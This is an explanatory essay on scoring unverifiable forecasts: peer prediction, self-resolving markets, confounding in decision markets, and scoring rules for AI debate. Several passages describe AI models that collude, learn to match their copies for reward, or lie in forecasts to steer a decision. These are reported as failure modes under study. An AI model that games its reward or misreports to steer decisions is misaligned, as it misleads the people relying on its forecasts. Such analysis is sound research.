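In the second study, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters did score each other. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast American deaths from COVID-19 and how the total would change if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies. (A plain conditional forecast could make a useful policy look harmful, because governments tend to act when deaths are rising.) These were the median estimates of the deaths each policy would prevent in 2020:

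| Policy | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, vaccine prize and contact tracing | 20,000 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
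| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The teams had no contact, yet their rankings correlated at 0.83. Some of this agreement follows from the questions. A bundle that contains a stay-at-home order should prevent at least as many deaths as the order alone, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people also rules out gatherings of more than 50.

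Nobody can observe how many lives a policy would have saved, so Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. A study of 114 European regions also found that restricting large gatherings was among the least effective measures, and that stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools. Other analyses found little sign that contact tracing reduced deaths. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked above every other single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical order was much stricter than most American ones.

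Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the study, adds that even a perfect match with the best research would not be very impressive, because a forecaster could have found the leading paper on the subject and reported its results. If both teams found the same paper, that would also explain why they agreed.

The forecasts of total deaths did resolve, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters scored on outcomes might also have guessed too low, but these forecasters had excellent records and a reason to match each other, and they were mostly wrong in the same direction.

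In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%. Seven people said they had used their own team's median to guess the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four had expected the other team to be biased in a particular direction.

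### Older ways to pay for agreement

The simplest form of peer prediction rewards two people when their answers match. An early example was a computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. Lehmann illustrates the drawback with a picture of an Iberian lynx, where a player who recognises the species should still type "lynx" because the other player probably won't recognise it.

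The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to make the expert's answer pay. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. If 30% of engineers say the levee will fail, but they predicted on average that only 20% would, the answer "it will fail" earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so they expect their honest answer to be the one that others underestimate. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The original method needs many respondents and a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't suit two debaters who say 5% and 20%.

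Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that there is still too little evidence to recommend using them. In most tests of the truth serum, researchers simply told people that honesty would earn them the most. This made people more honest, but it would probably have worked whatever formula the researchers used.

In an experiment with a simpler method, people played repeatedly and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a control group paid a fixed fee was more truthful. This is worrying for AI training because a model plays the same game many times and gets better at whatever earns reward.

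### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method in which forecasters take turns. Each one sees all the earlier forecasts and adds another. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If the final forecaster says r, someone who said q gets a score of

r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

This is the average log score the forecast would get if the event happened with probability r (the negative of cross-entropy). The final forecaster should know more than any of the others because it has seen all their forecasts.

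The score can reward a forecaster for lying. Srinivasan and colleagues show this with two forecasters who start at 50%. The first will see evidence that justifies either 49% or 99%. The second has almost no evidence and believes whatever the first reports. Suppose the evidence justifies 49%. If the first forecaster reports 49%, the second also ends up near 49%, and the first scores −0.693. If the first lies and reports 99%, the second ends up near 99%, and the first scores −0.055. The two forecasters agree in both cases, but agreement on a nearly certain forecast scores much better.

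The solution is to place many forecasters with their own evidence between the liar and the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the liar can distort the final forecast, and this limit shrinks exponentially with the number of later forecasters, k. If each has a test of the levee that is right 70% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming, the limit is 0.48 × 0.917ᵏ. It falls below one percentage point with 45 later forecasters.

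Forecasters must not know they are near the end, so the market closes with a small probability α after each forecast. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, and the market scores everyone before them. To score 100 forecasters on average when k is 45, the designer sets α at 1/145.

The market also subtracts the previous forecaster's score, so it pays only for improvement. Suppose the last person said 5%, the next says 20%, and the final forecast is 18%. The person who said 20% earns

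0.18 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.82 × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.11

If the final forecast were 6%, they would lose about 0.08. If everyone repeats the number before them, nobody after the first person earns anything. Repeating is still an equilibrium, but forecasters earn less in it than in the honest one.

The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have conditionally independent evidence. Conditional independence means that someone who already knows whether the flood happens cannot predict one forecaster's evidence any better by seeing another's. This may be roughly true if one forecaster tests the clay and another studies rainfall, but it is false if they all read the same survey.

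Suppose the chance of a flood starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and five forecasters each have evidence that doubles the odds. If the five pieces of evidence are separate, the odds rise to 32 to 19, or 63%. If all five forecasters have read the same survey, the odds should rise only to 2 to 19, or about 10%. If nobody realises that they share a source, the market will still reach 63% and pay the earlier forecasters for moving towards it. Srinivasan and colleagues note that ordinary prediction markets also rely on the assumption that the evidence is separate to guarantee honesty. But an ordinary market pays out on what happened, which gives traders a reason to find the mistake.

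### Language models as peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target) before and after reading another's (the source). The source earns

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

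If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 30%, the source scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, the source loses about 0.7. The participants take turns in both roles. The expert never has to decide who is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants. The method assumes that a model that understands a problem can help predict both the right answer and other models' mistakes.

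To test this as a training method, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this without using any correct answers. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

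Peer prediction was also better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were much stronger than the model scoring them. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak scoring model can't work out the answer alone, so it depends heavily on what it reads, and an honest answer helps it far more than a deceptive one. This is promising for debate, where the judge is weaker than the debaters by design.

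But the advantage disappeared with larger scoring models. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores matched whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
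| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When the researchers averaged scores over whole subjects, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. None of their questions were forecasts, so a designer would have to repeat this test on short-range forecasts and hope the best expert was also the best at longer-range ones.

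Whether honest participants score better also depends on how many others lie. With four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored better when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The theoretical guarantees cover only a participant that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

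### When the peers are copies

In a debate, both debaters may be copies of one model, as they were in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The copies have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. They can also settle on a common answer without communicating, because each can use its own answer to predict the other's.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how much this matters when AI agents trade in a prediction market. A thousand agents that ran on the same model provided only as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasters are worth

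n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A value of 1.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, and at that correlation even a million copies would still be worth only 1.4. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may make the correlation look higher than it usually is. Mixing different models reduced it substantially.

Shared errors are a problem for every method in this family, because a score based on agreement can't detect them. Suppose two groups make the forecasts

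f₁ = p + s + e₁ and f₂ = p + s + e₂

where p is the true chance, s is an error that both groups make, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. The gap between the forecasts is e₁ − e₂, and s has cancelled out. If the true chance of a flood is 20%, the shared error is −15 percentage points and the separate errors are typically one point, both groups will say about 5%. Their forecasts will typically differ by only 1.4 points. Reciprocal scoring would then reward both groups almost fully for forecasts that are 15 points too low.

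Identical copies violate the assumption of conditional independence. Even someone who knew that the flood was coming could use one copy's forecast of 5% to predict that the next copy would also forecast 5%. In a self-resolving market, the 45 later forecasters would add no new evidence, so they could not reduce the effect of an early lie or correct an honest mistake.

Reciprocal scoring has the same problem when the forecasters are copies of one model. Anna prevented lazy answers because she was honest regardless of what Bob and Charlie did. Copies share the same training, so if it makes one lazy, the others will be lazy too. Training a model only to match its copies also gives it no separate incentive to be accurate, so α is zero unless earlier training provided one. The model could get the full reward by answering 5% to every question, since its copies would do the same. It wouldn't need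 to plan this, because training reinforces any answers that match.

Rewarding forecasters only for improving on the previous forecast makes a fixed answer less attractive, but it can allow other exploits. Srinivasan and colleagues describe one in markets that score each forecast against another made a fixed, even number of turns later. If forecasters alternate between 0% and 100%, each forecast is the opposite of the previous one and matches the one it is scored against, which earns an infinite payoff. People are unlikely to coordinate on this, but training might produce it. Scoring everyone against a single final forecast limits how much the designer can lose.

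### Choosing a panel for a debate

If the authority rewarded A and B for matching each other, they could stop arguing and report the same number. The authority would do better to score them against an outside panel, and to keep rewarding each debater with its own score minus the other's. A panel of human forecasters and models from several developers would probably share fewer errors than copies of one model, though its members would all have learned from many of the same books and flood records.

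A panel of top human forecasters can share errors too. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants forecast how well language models would do on three tests, one of them in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred, while experts on the subject assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the tournament had scored experts by their distance from the superforecasters, an expert could have improved their score on the mathematics question by lowering their forecast from 21.4% to 9.3%, even though this would have made the forecast worse.

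The authority also has to decide what the panel sees. If the panel reads the whole debate, A can gain by misleading the panel, just as the forecaster who falsely said 99% did. Rewarding debaters for predicting the judge's later opinion creates the same incentive. If the panel reads none of the debate, neither debater has a reason to bring up the poor clay, because doing so won't change the median.

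A compromise is to show the panel only the claims the authority has checked, such as the inspection schedule and the corrected river flow, and hide both debaters' numbers. B then gains from any evidence about the clay that moves the panel's median towards 20%, and A gains from inspection records that move it towards 5%. Both debaters can still choose evidence selectively, but each has a reason to supply what the other leaves out.

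*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls scores like these a "silver standard" and recommends treating them warily. It proposes asking forecasters to predict the other team's median whenever they answer a question that will take years to resolve, and trusting such scores only if they also help to predict things that can be checked. The authority could start by asking its panel about next season's inspections and measuring how closely the members' errors are correlated. A high correlation would be a good reason to give little weight to their agreement about the twenty-year flood. A low correlation would be less informative, because the members could still share a mistaken belief about how clay ages that one season of inspections would not reveal.

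## What a conditional forecast says about cause

Scores, consistency checks and panels don't settle what the question means, and "the chance of a serious flood under the new plan" can mean different things. A and B could agree on every fact about the river and still give different numbers because they read the question differently.

### Three questions about one flood

News that the authority has adopted the new plan is also evidence about the levee. The authority may have felt safe cutting inspections because its engineers found the levee sound. The chance of a flood given that the authority adopted the plan is a conditional forecast, which statisticians write as P(flood | plan).

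The authority needs to know what will happen if it adopts the plan, and adopting a plan doesn't strengthen old clay. Statisticians write this causal forecast as P(flood | do(plan)). The "do" means someone sets the plan from outside, so nothing else changes except through the plan's effects.

Suppose the authority adopts the plan and a flood comes in 2040. Residents will ask whether it would have happened under the old plan. This is a counterfactual about one particular flood, so the answer has to keep the actual storm and clay and change only the plan.

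The authority can run only one plan on this river over these twenty years, so it never sees what the other plan would have done. It can look at districts that chose differently, but those districts may differ in other ways too.

### How accurate forecasts can favour a harmful plan

Suppose the new plan adds three percentage points of flood risk everywhere. Districts with sound levees mostly adopt it, and districts with weak levees mostly don't:

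| | Flood risk, sound levee | Flood risk, weak levee | Districts with sound levees | Average flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 8% | 28% | 90% | 10% |
| Old plan | 5% | 25% | 30% | 19% |

The averages are 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10% for the harmful plan and 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 25% = 19% for the old one. A forecaster who knows only which plan a district chose should give these numbers, and they make the harmful plan look almost twice as safe.

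The soundness of the levee is a common cause, or confounder, because it affects both the choice of plan and the chance of a flood. Adopting districts are 60 percentage points more likely to have a sound levee, and a sound levee lowers the risk by 20 points, so the common cause makes the plan look 0.6 × 20 = 12 points safer than it is. The plan actually raises the risk by 3 points, which leaves the 9-point gap in the table.

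To get the causal forecast, the forecaster has to apply each plan to the same mix of levees:

P(flood | do(plan)) = P(flood | plan, sound) × P(sound) + P(flood | plan, weak) × P(weak)

If half the districts adopt the new plan, 60% of all levees are sound. The causal forecasts are then 16% with the new plan and 13% with the old one.

A proper scoring rule doesn't correct the mistake. The designer can score a forecast about the new plan only where someone adopts the plan, and has to cancel the forecast everywhere else. The best report under that rule is 10%, and a debater who gives the causal answer of 16% loses points.

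A common cause can also make a useful policy look harmful. This could have happened with mask mandates if Karger and colleagues had asked their COVID-19 forecasters for plain conditional forecasts.

### Whether a flood would have happened anyway

Even perfect causal forecasts don't settle the residents' question. Suppose a huge trial has shown that sound levees flood 8% of the time under the new plan and 5% under the old one. If the new plan only adds floods, then five of every eight floods under it (62.5%) would have happened anyway. But if the new plan prevents every flood the old plan would have allowed, by moving money to the weakest spots, and causes different floods elsewhere, then none of the eight would have happened anyway. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because each levee is under only one plan.

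Evidence about the particular flood can narrow the range, but only with a model of how floods happen. In a toy program, a levee breaches when the storm's force exceeds the clay's strength plus the number of inspections. The strength is a hidden whole number from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely. A storm of force 9 hits a levee that has had two inspections, and the levee breaches. Would four inspections have saved it?

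The breach shows that the strength was at most 6. With four inspections, the levee would still have breached at a strength of 4 or less, so the chance that the flood would have happened anyway is 4/6, or 67%. Before the storm, the chance of a breach with four inspections and a storm of that force was only 4/10. The counterfactual probability is higher because the breach is evidence that the clay was weak, and a counterfactual has to include that evidence.

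### The dispute over decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about this gap in decision markets, where people bet on an outcome under each of several choices and the organiser cancels the bets on the choices that aren't made. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using the market prices to choose policies, a form of government he called futarchy.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) illustrates the problem with seven equally likely states of the world before an American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. A nuclear attack happens in two of the seven, whoever wins, so the causal forecast is 2/7 for both candidates. But Clinton wins in three of the seven and Bush in four, and each group includes one attack. The market would therefore price the risk at 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, even though every trader in the example knows that the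 election doesn't affect the risk. The prices differ because the election and the attack have a common cause, which is whether North Korea's leader stays in power.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) discusses a real prediction market that used internet points instead of money. The market implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thought the no-fly zone probably would raise the risk. But part of the gap could come from what the declaration would reveal, because leaders aggressive enough to declare a no-fly zone might take other dangerous steps too.

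Hanson accepts in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates can differ. In his example, a company's board knows exactly what its shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The board will fire the executive only when that is better for the shares. Traders pricing the shares given a firing therefore average over only the cases where firing makes sense, and those pricing them given that the executive stays average over only the cases where staying makes sense. In the worst case he could construct, the two prices favour keeping the executive even though the board should fire the executive based on the traders' own information.

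He argues that such reversals are rare, and that the gap exists only when decision makers use information that the prices don't reflect. He therefore proposes that decision makers trade in the market or publish what they know, and that everyone know exactly when the decision will come. His claim that reversals are rare rests on a set of diagrams with different correlations between the two share values, which are weak evidence of how often real decisions go wrong.

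### The coin market

Dynomight later proposed a sharper test, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran it as a real market. Hanson reproduces the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on whether each coin will land heads. A day before the market closes, the organiser reveals which way coin B lands. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other.

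Anyone who had to pick a coin at the start should pick A. But a bet on B carries almost no risk. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and everyone who bet on B gets their money back. If B is the heads coin, the organiser flips B and the bet pays a dollar. B is therefore worth far more than 59 cents to a trader. Its price rose to about 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user added side markets to correct the price, but they made no difference.

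Heads is almost certain given that the organiser flips B, so the price was a good conditional forecast. But it was a bad forecast of what would happen if someone flipped B straight away.

In this version the market still chooses the right coin, because the prices adjust after the reveal. Dynomight has a second version in which it need not. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and anything else does nothing. The market is then as likely to close before the reveal as after it. If traders expect the organiser to flip B whenever the truth is still secret, the chance of heads given that B gets flipped is

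(½ × 0.59 + ½ × 0.59) / (½ + ½ × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

B trades at about 74 cents, compared with 60 for A, and half the time the organiser flips B without knowing what it is. Flipping B is then the wrong choice, though it is worse by only one percentage point.

Hanson agrees that both versions distort the prices. He says this happens because information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. For the second version, he suggests a new market before each possible closing time, with the options to flip A, flip B or wait. Traders could then no longer count on a reveal that might not happen.

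The Manifold article calls the coin market artificial, since real decisions seldom come with exact odds or a scheduled revelation. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which damages elections without proving that elections can't work. It describes a second experiment, in which a market chose moves in rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles and won 4–3. The win is no evidence for decision markets, because a player moving at random would win such a match half the time.

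It is quite normal, however, for a flood authority to schedule the collection of new information between the forecasts and the decision. Suppose there is a 60% chance that its levee is sound, and it will commission a survey of the clay after the debate and adopt the new plan only if the survey finds the levee sound. Accurate conditional forecasts made before the survey then put the risk at 8% with the new plan and 25% without it. If the authority reads these numbers as the effects of the plans, it will wrongly conclude that the new plan cuts the risk by two thirds. The simplest remedy, which Hanson proposes, is to ask for the forecasts after the survey.

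### When only the forecasts decide

Anders_H and Hanson both suggest letting the market alone make the decision. For the flood authority, this would mean announcing that it will adopt the plan if the final forecasts put its risk below the old plan's, and for no other reason. Someone who has seen the final forecasts then already knows the ruling, so the ruling tells them nothing more about the clay. For the adopted plan,

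P(flood | plan adopted, final forecasts) = P(flood | do(plan), final forecasts)

That removes outside common causes, such as a private survey or the officials' temperament, but only for someone who has seen the final forecasts. If A submits a sealed number and only B has seen the survey, A should reason that the authority will adopt the plan only if B's number is low, and that B's number will be low only if the levee is sound. A's honest conditional forecast is then 8%, although A's honest causal forecast is 16%.

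*Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern*, an essay from January 2026, goes further and argues that a market creates its own common causes. Imagine a proposal for a huge bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. It would waste half a billion dollars. But if traders believe that a market would approve such a thing only in good times, approval becomes good news about the economy. In the essay's model, the gap between expected welfare with and without approval is

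(welfare in good times − welfare in bad times) × (chance of good times given approval − chance of good times given rejection) + the policy's own effect

Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, the bull costs 5, and news of its approval raises the estimated chance of good times from 30% to 70%. The bull then looks better than no bull by 50 × 0.4 − 5 = 15 points. A bailout looks worse than it is, because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

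The arithmetic is right, but the model assumes the link between approval and good times. The essay argues that a shared superstition among traders could create this link and sustain itself. But a rich trader could break the superstition. In good times a contract on approval of the bull is worth 95, and superstitious traders might price a contract on rejection at 50. A trader who knows that times are good can buy rejection contracts until their price passes 95. The market then rejects the bull and each contract pays 100. A small trader can't move the decision and would only get a refund, so the superstition may well survive in a thin market, but the essay doesn't show that this is what normally happens.

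Its real-world evidence is also thin, as it admits. Ford once ran markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them, and the prices for unpopular features were too high. Traders may have reasoned that Ford wouldn't test a bad idea. But Ford may also have cancelled bets on features it never showed to customers, which makes the prices hard to interpret.

As a workaround, Alexander suggests in *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls* (January 2026) betting now on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In his example, an oil discovery would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances in the next election. With or without oil, growth is three points higher under the Democrats, but ordinary conditional markets show a gap of only 1.4 points. By the eve of the election everyone knows whether there is oil, so the prices that day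 differ by the full three points, and so do today's predictions of them.

The flood authority could do the same by asking A and B to predict what a panel will say about each plan once the survey results are in. The expected answers are 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 28% = 16% and 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%, which are the causal forecasts. As Alexander acknowledges, this fails if something still hidden on the eve of the decision affects both the decision and the outcome.

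Dynomight is right that conditional forecasts don't measure effects by default, and Hanson is right that good timing and shared information can remove most of the difference. But Hanson's remedy is hard for a public body to apply. The authority will also consider its budget, and if it adopts the new, cheaper plan only when money is short, adoption becomes a sign that repairs will be late as well. The new plan would then look worse than it is. Choosing the plan at random would break this link, but the authority could then no longer choose the plan it thinks is better. It can at least tell both debaters everything it knows, including the state of its budget, and take their final numbers just before it rules.

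### How well language models answer what-if questions

A debater that makes causal forecasts needs to reason well about situations that never happened. Researchers can test this skill on questions where someone has already measured the answer.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) covers 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had estimated with randomised trials or similar methods. Four models predicted what would have happened without each policy. They were right in 79.6% of 8,000 trials overall, and GPT-5.2, the best of them, was right in 96.3% of its trials. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine each got 25 or 26 of the 40 right.

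The overall figure flatters the models. Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to all fourteen was no, so a model that always said no would have scored perfectly on them. The other 26 cases asked whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same. There the models averaged 69.3%, and the wording of the question mattered a great deal:

| Instruction to the model | Right answers on the 26 cases |
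|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Think step by step about causes and confounders | 93.1% |
| Fill in a template of causes and confounders | 94% |
| Answer as an experienced econometrician | 53.3% |
| Consider that some analysts see no real effect | 34.2% |

In the last row, one sentence about unnamed analysts cut accuracy by more than half. This matters for debate because an opposing debater can keep supplying such sentences. The step-by-step instructions helped less when the true result was surprising. In one well-known study, daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The models got this case right only 39% of the time. Taking a majority vote over ten answers barely helped, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

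He chose policies prominent enough that studies of them were probably in the models' training data. The models didn't answer better when the studies were more heavily cited, and He concludes that they weren't just recalling results. But the comparison covers only 40 cases, all of them prominent, so it can't rule out that the models remembered the results. A model may know what happened when a state raised its minimum wage and still be unable to predict how a new inspection schedule will affect a levee.

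Programs like the toy levee avoid the problem of memory, because a researcher can invent a new one and rerun it with one line changed. They also allow a test that needs no answer key. After asking a model what four inspections would have done, the researcher asks what would follow in that imagined world if there had been only two. The answer should be the breach that actually happened. If the model gives a different answer, it has lost track of the storm or the clay somewhere. Passing shows only that its answers are consistent, so it may still be wrong about both. But a program has an exact answer only because its author wrote down how storms, clay and inspections combine, which is what A and B disagree about.

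Most of the authority's questions look more like those in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Nobody knows the answers, so another model, GPT-5.4, graded the explanations. Half the score measured whether the explanation supported each causal step it claimed, and half whether it covered the mechanisms and limits that a good answer to that question should mention. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. All six models supported their causal steps better on science and technology than on history and society. Among the weaker answers, the most common fault for every model was a missing link between a cause and its supposed effect.

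These grades agreed fairly well with human graders' (correlation 0.83). But as Wang and colleagues point out, they measure whether an explanation is coherent, and a false explanation can be coherent too. High scores on He's cases are better evidence because the answers came from real-world results, but they are evidence only about policies that someone has studied.

### What a judge can ask for

He's results suggest asking models for causes and confounders. Doing so made the models more accurate, and it also gives an opponent and a judge something to examine.

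The authority can require each debater to set out the path from plan to flood. B might say that with fewer inspections, crews find animal burrows later, so water seeps through the levee for longer and the clay gives way in a storm. The authority can check how quickly crews found burrows under each schedule, even though it can't check the 20%.

Each debater should also list everything that might affect both the choice of plan and the chance of a flood. If A points out that adopting districts flood less, B can reply that they had better levees to begin with, and old inspection records will show whether they did. The authority can then estimate how much of the gap the levees explain by multiplying the difference in the share of sound levees by the amount a sound levee lowers the risk. If a sound levee lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, B has to show that the shares differ by at least 45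 points to explain all of a 9-point gap.

A could abuse this procedure by adjusting for the wrong things. For example, A might compare only districts where inspectors found the same number of cracks. The new plan halves inspections on the oldest stretch, so a levee under the plan probably has more cracks than one without it where inspectors found the same number. The comparison would confuse the amount of damage with the effort spent looking for it. Dynomight's rule is to adjust for everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision affects. Even if A chooses the factors honestly, the list soon gets too long to handle. Ten yes-or-no common causes divide the districts into 1,024 groups, most of them empty.

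Comparable cases in which the plan was chosen at random are better evidence than any list. A randomised trial would be ideal, but floods are too rare for a trial to measure the plan's effect on them directly. To distinguish a flood risk of 8% from one of 5% by two standard errors, researchers would need about 540 districts on each plan for twenty years. A trial that measured seepage or failed inspections could finish in a few seasons with far fewer levees, though the debaters would still have to argue about how seepage leads to floods.

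Some past decisions were already nearly random. Hanson once suggested that markets on the effects of an election should count only if the vote is very close, because the winner is then almost random. The authority could likewise look for districts whose boards accepted or rejected a similar plan by a single vote. Dynomight cautions that a close election can have effects of its own, and the same applies here, since an evenly divided board may carry out the plan badly.

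Once a flood has happened, the most useful evidence is usually at the site. If the levee gave way at a burrow on a stretch that had just missed its inspection, the old plan might well have prevented the flood. If the river rose over an intact levee, the flood would almost certainly have happened under either plan.

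## Keeping forecasts honest when they decide the action

Suppose the authority has asked the right causal question and will adopt whichever plan looks safer in the forecasts. Its choice then determines which forecasts anyone can score, so a debater can get a good score either by forecasting well or by steering the authority towards a plan that is easy to forecast.

### How a proper score rewards steering

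*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats the standard example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision maker can take action 1, which leads to a good outcome 50% of the time, or action 2, which does so 25% of the time. An expert knows both numbers and forecasts the chance of a good outcome for each action. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast, and the expert gets the log score for that forecast.

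If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes action 1, and the expert's average score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. Suppose the expert instead reports only 20% for action 1, while still reporting 25% for action 2. The decision maker then takes action 2, and the expert averages

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

This is a better score, although the lie has halved the chance of a good outcome. The expert's record will also look clean, because its forecast for the action taken was exactly right and nobody ever tests the false forecast.

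The lie improves the forecaster's expected score because, under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasters score better on predictable events. If an event has probability p, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is worst at 50%.

This happens to do no harm when the plans have a low risk of flooding. If the real risks are 13% under the old plan and 16% under the new one, an honest forecaster expects Brier scores of 0.113 and 0.134 respectively, so it also prefers the safer plan. But suppose the authority is also considering giving up the levee, which would make a serious flood 97% likely and give an honest forecaster an expected score of only 0.029. A forecaster could honestly report 97% for that option and falsely report 99% for both maintenance plans. An authority that believed these numbers would give up the levee.

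Othman and Sandholm proved that when a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that they end up with the best action and an honest forecast for it. A symmetric rule's score depends only on the forecast probabilities and what happened, not on which outcomes the decision maker wants.

Paying experts for improving on an earlier forecast creates a similar problem. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the forecast for B. If the expert says so, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast didn't change. If the expert pretends B is incompetent, the manager hires A and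 the expert gets paid for correcting A's forecast.

### Choosing the plan by lottery

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by making the choice partly random. The decision maker gives every action some chance, draws one, and divides the expert's score by the chance that the drawn action had. If action a has chance dₐ and its forecast has an expected score of sₐ, the expert's average payment is

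Σ dₐ × (sₐ / dₐ) = Σ sₐ

The chances cancel out in the average payment, so an expert who cares only about that average gains nothing by changing them. It does best by reporting honestly for every action, as it would if every action's outcome could be observed. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that forecasters don't need to know the chances when they report, as long as they trust that none is zero.

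The lottery requires large payments when one of the plans is bad and so gets only a small chance of being chosen. Suppose A forecasts a 5% chance of a flood under the new plan and B forecasts 20%, payments are $1,000 per Brier point, and the authority gives the new plan a 1% chance. With ordinary scoring, A would pay B $262.50 if the new plan was used and there was a flood, and B would pay A $37.50 if there was none. The lottery multiplies these amounts by 100, to $26,250 and $3,750.

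The data also arrive slowly. If B is right, it takes about 114 independent results to distinguish a forecast of 5% from one of 20%. If each decision has a 1% chance of using the new plan, the authority would need about 11,400 decisions to collect those results. If the old plan's risk is 13%, the 114 uses of the new plan would also cause about eight more serious floods than the old plan would.

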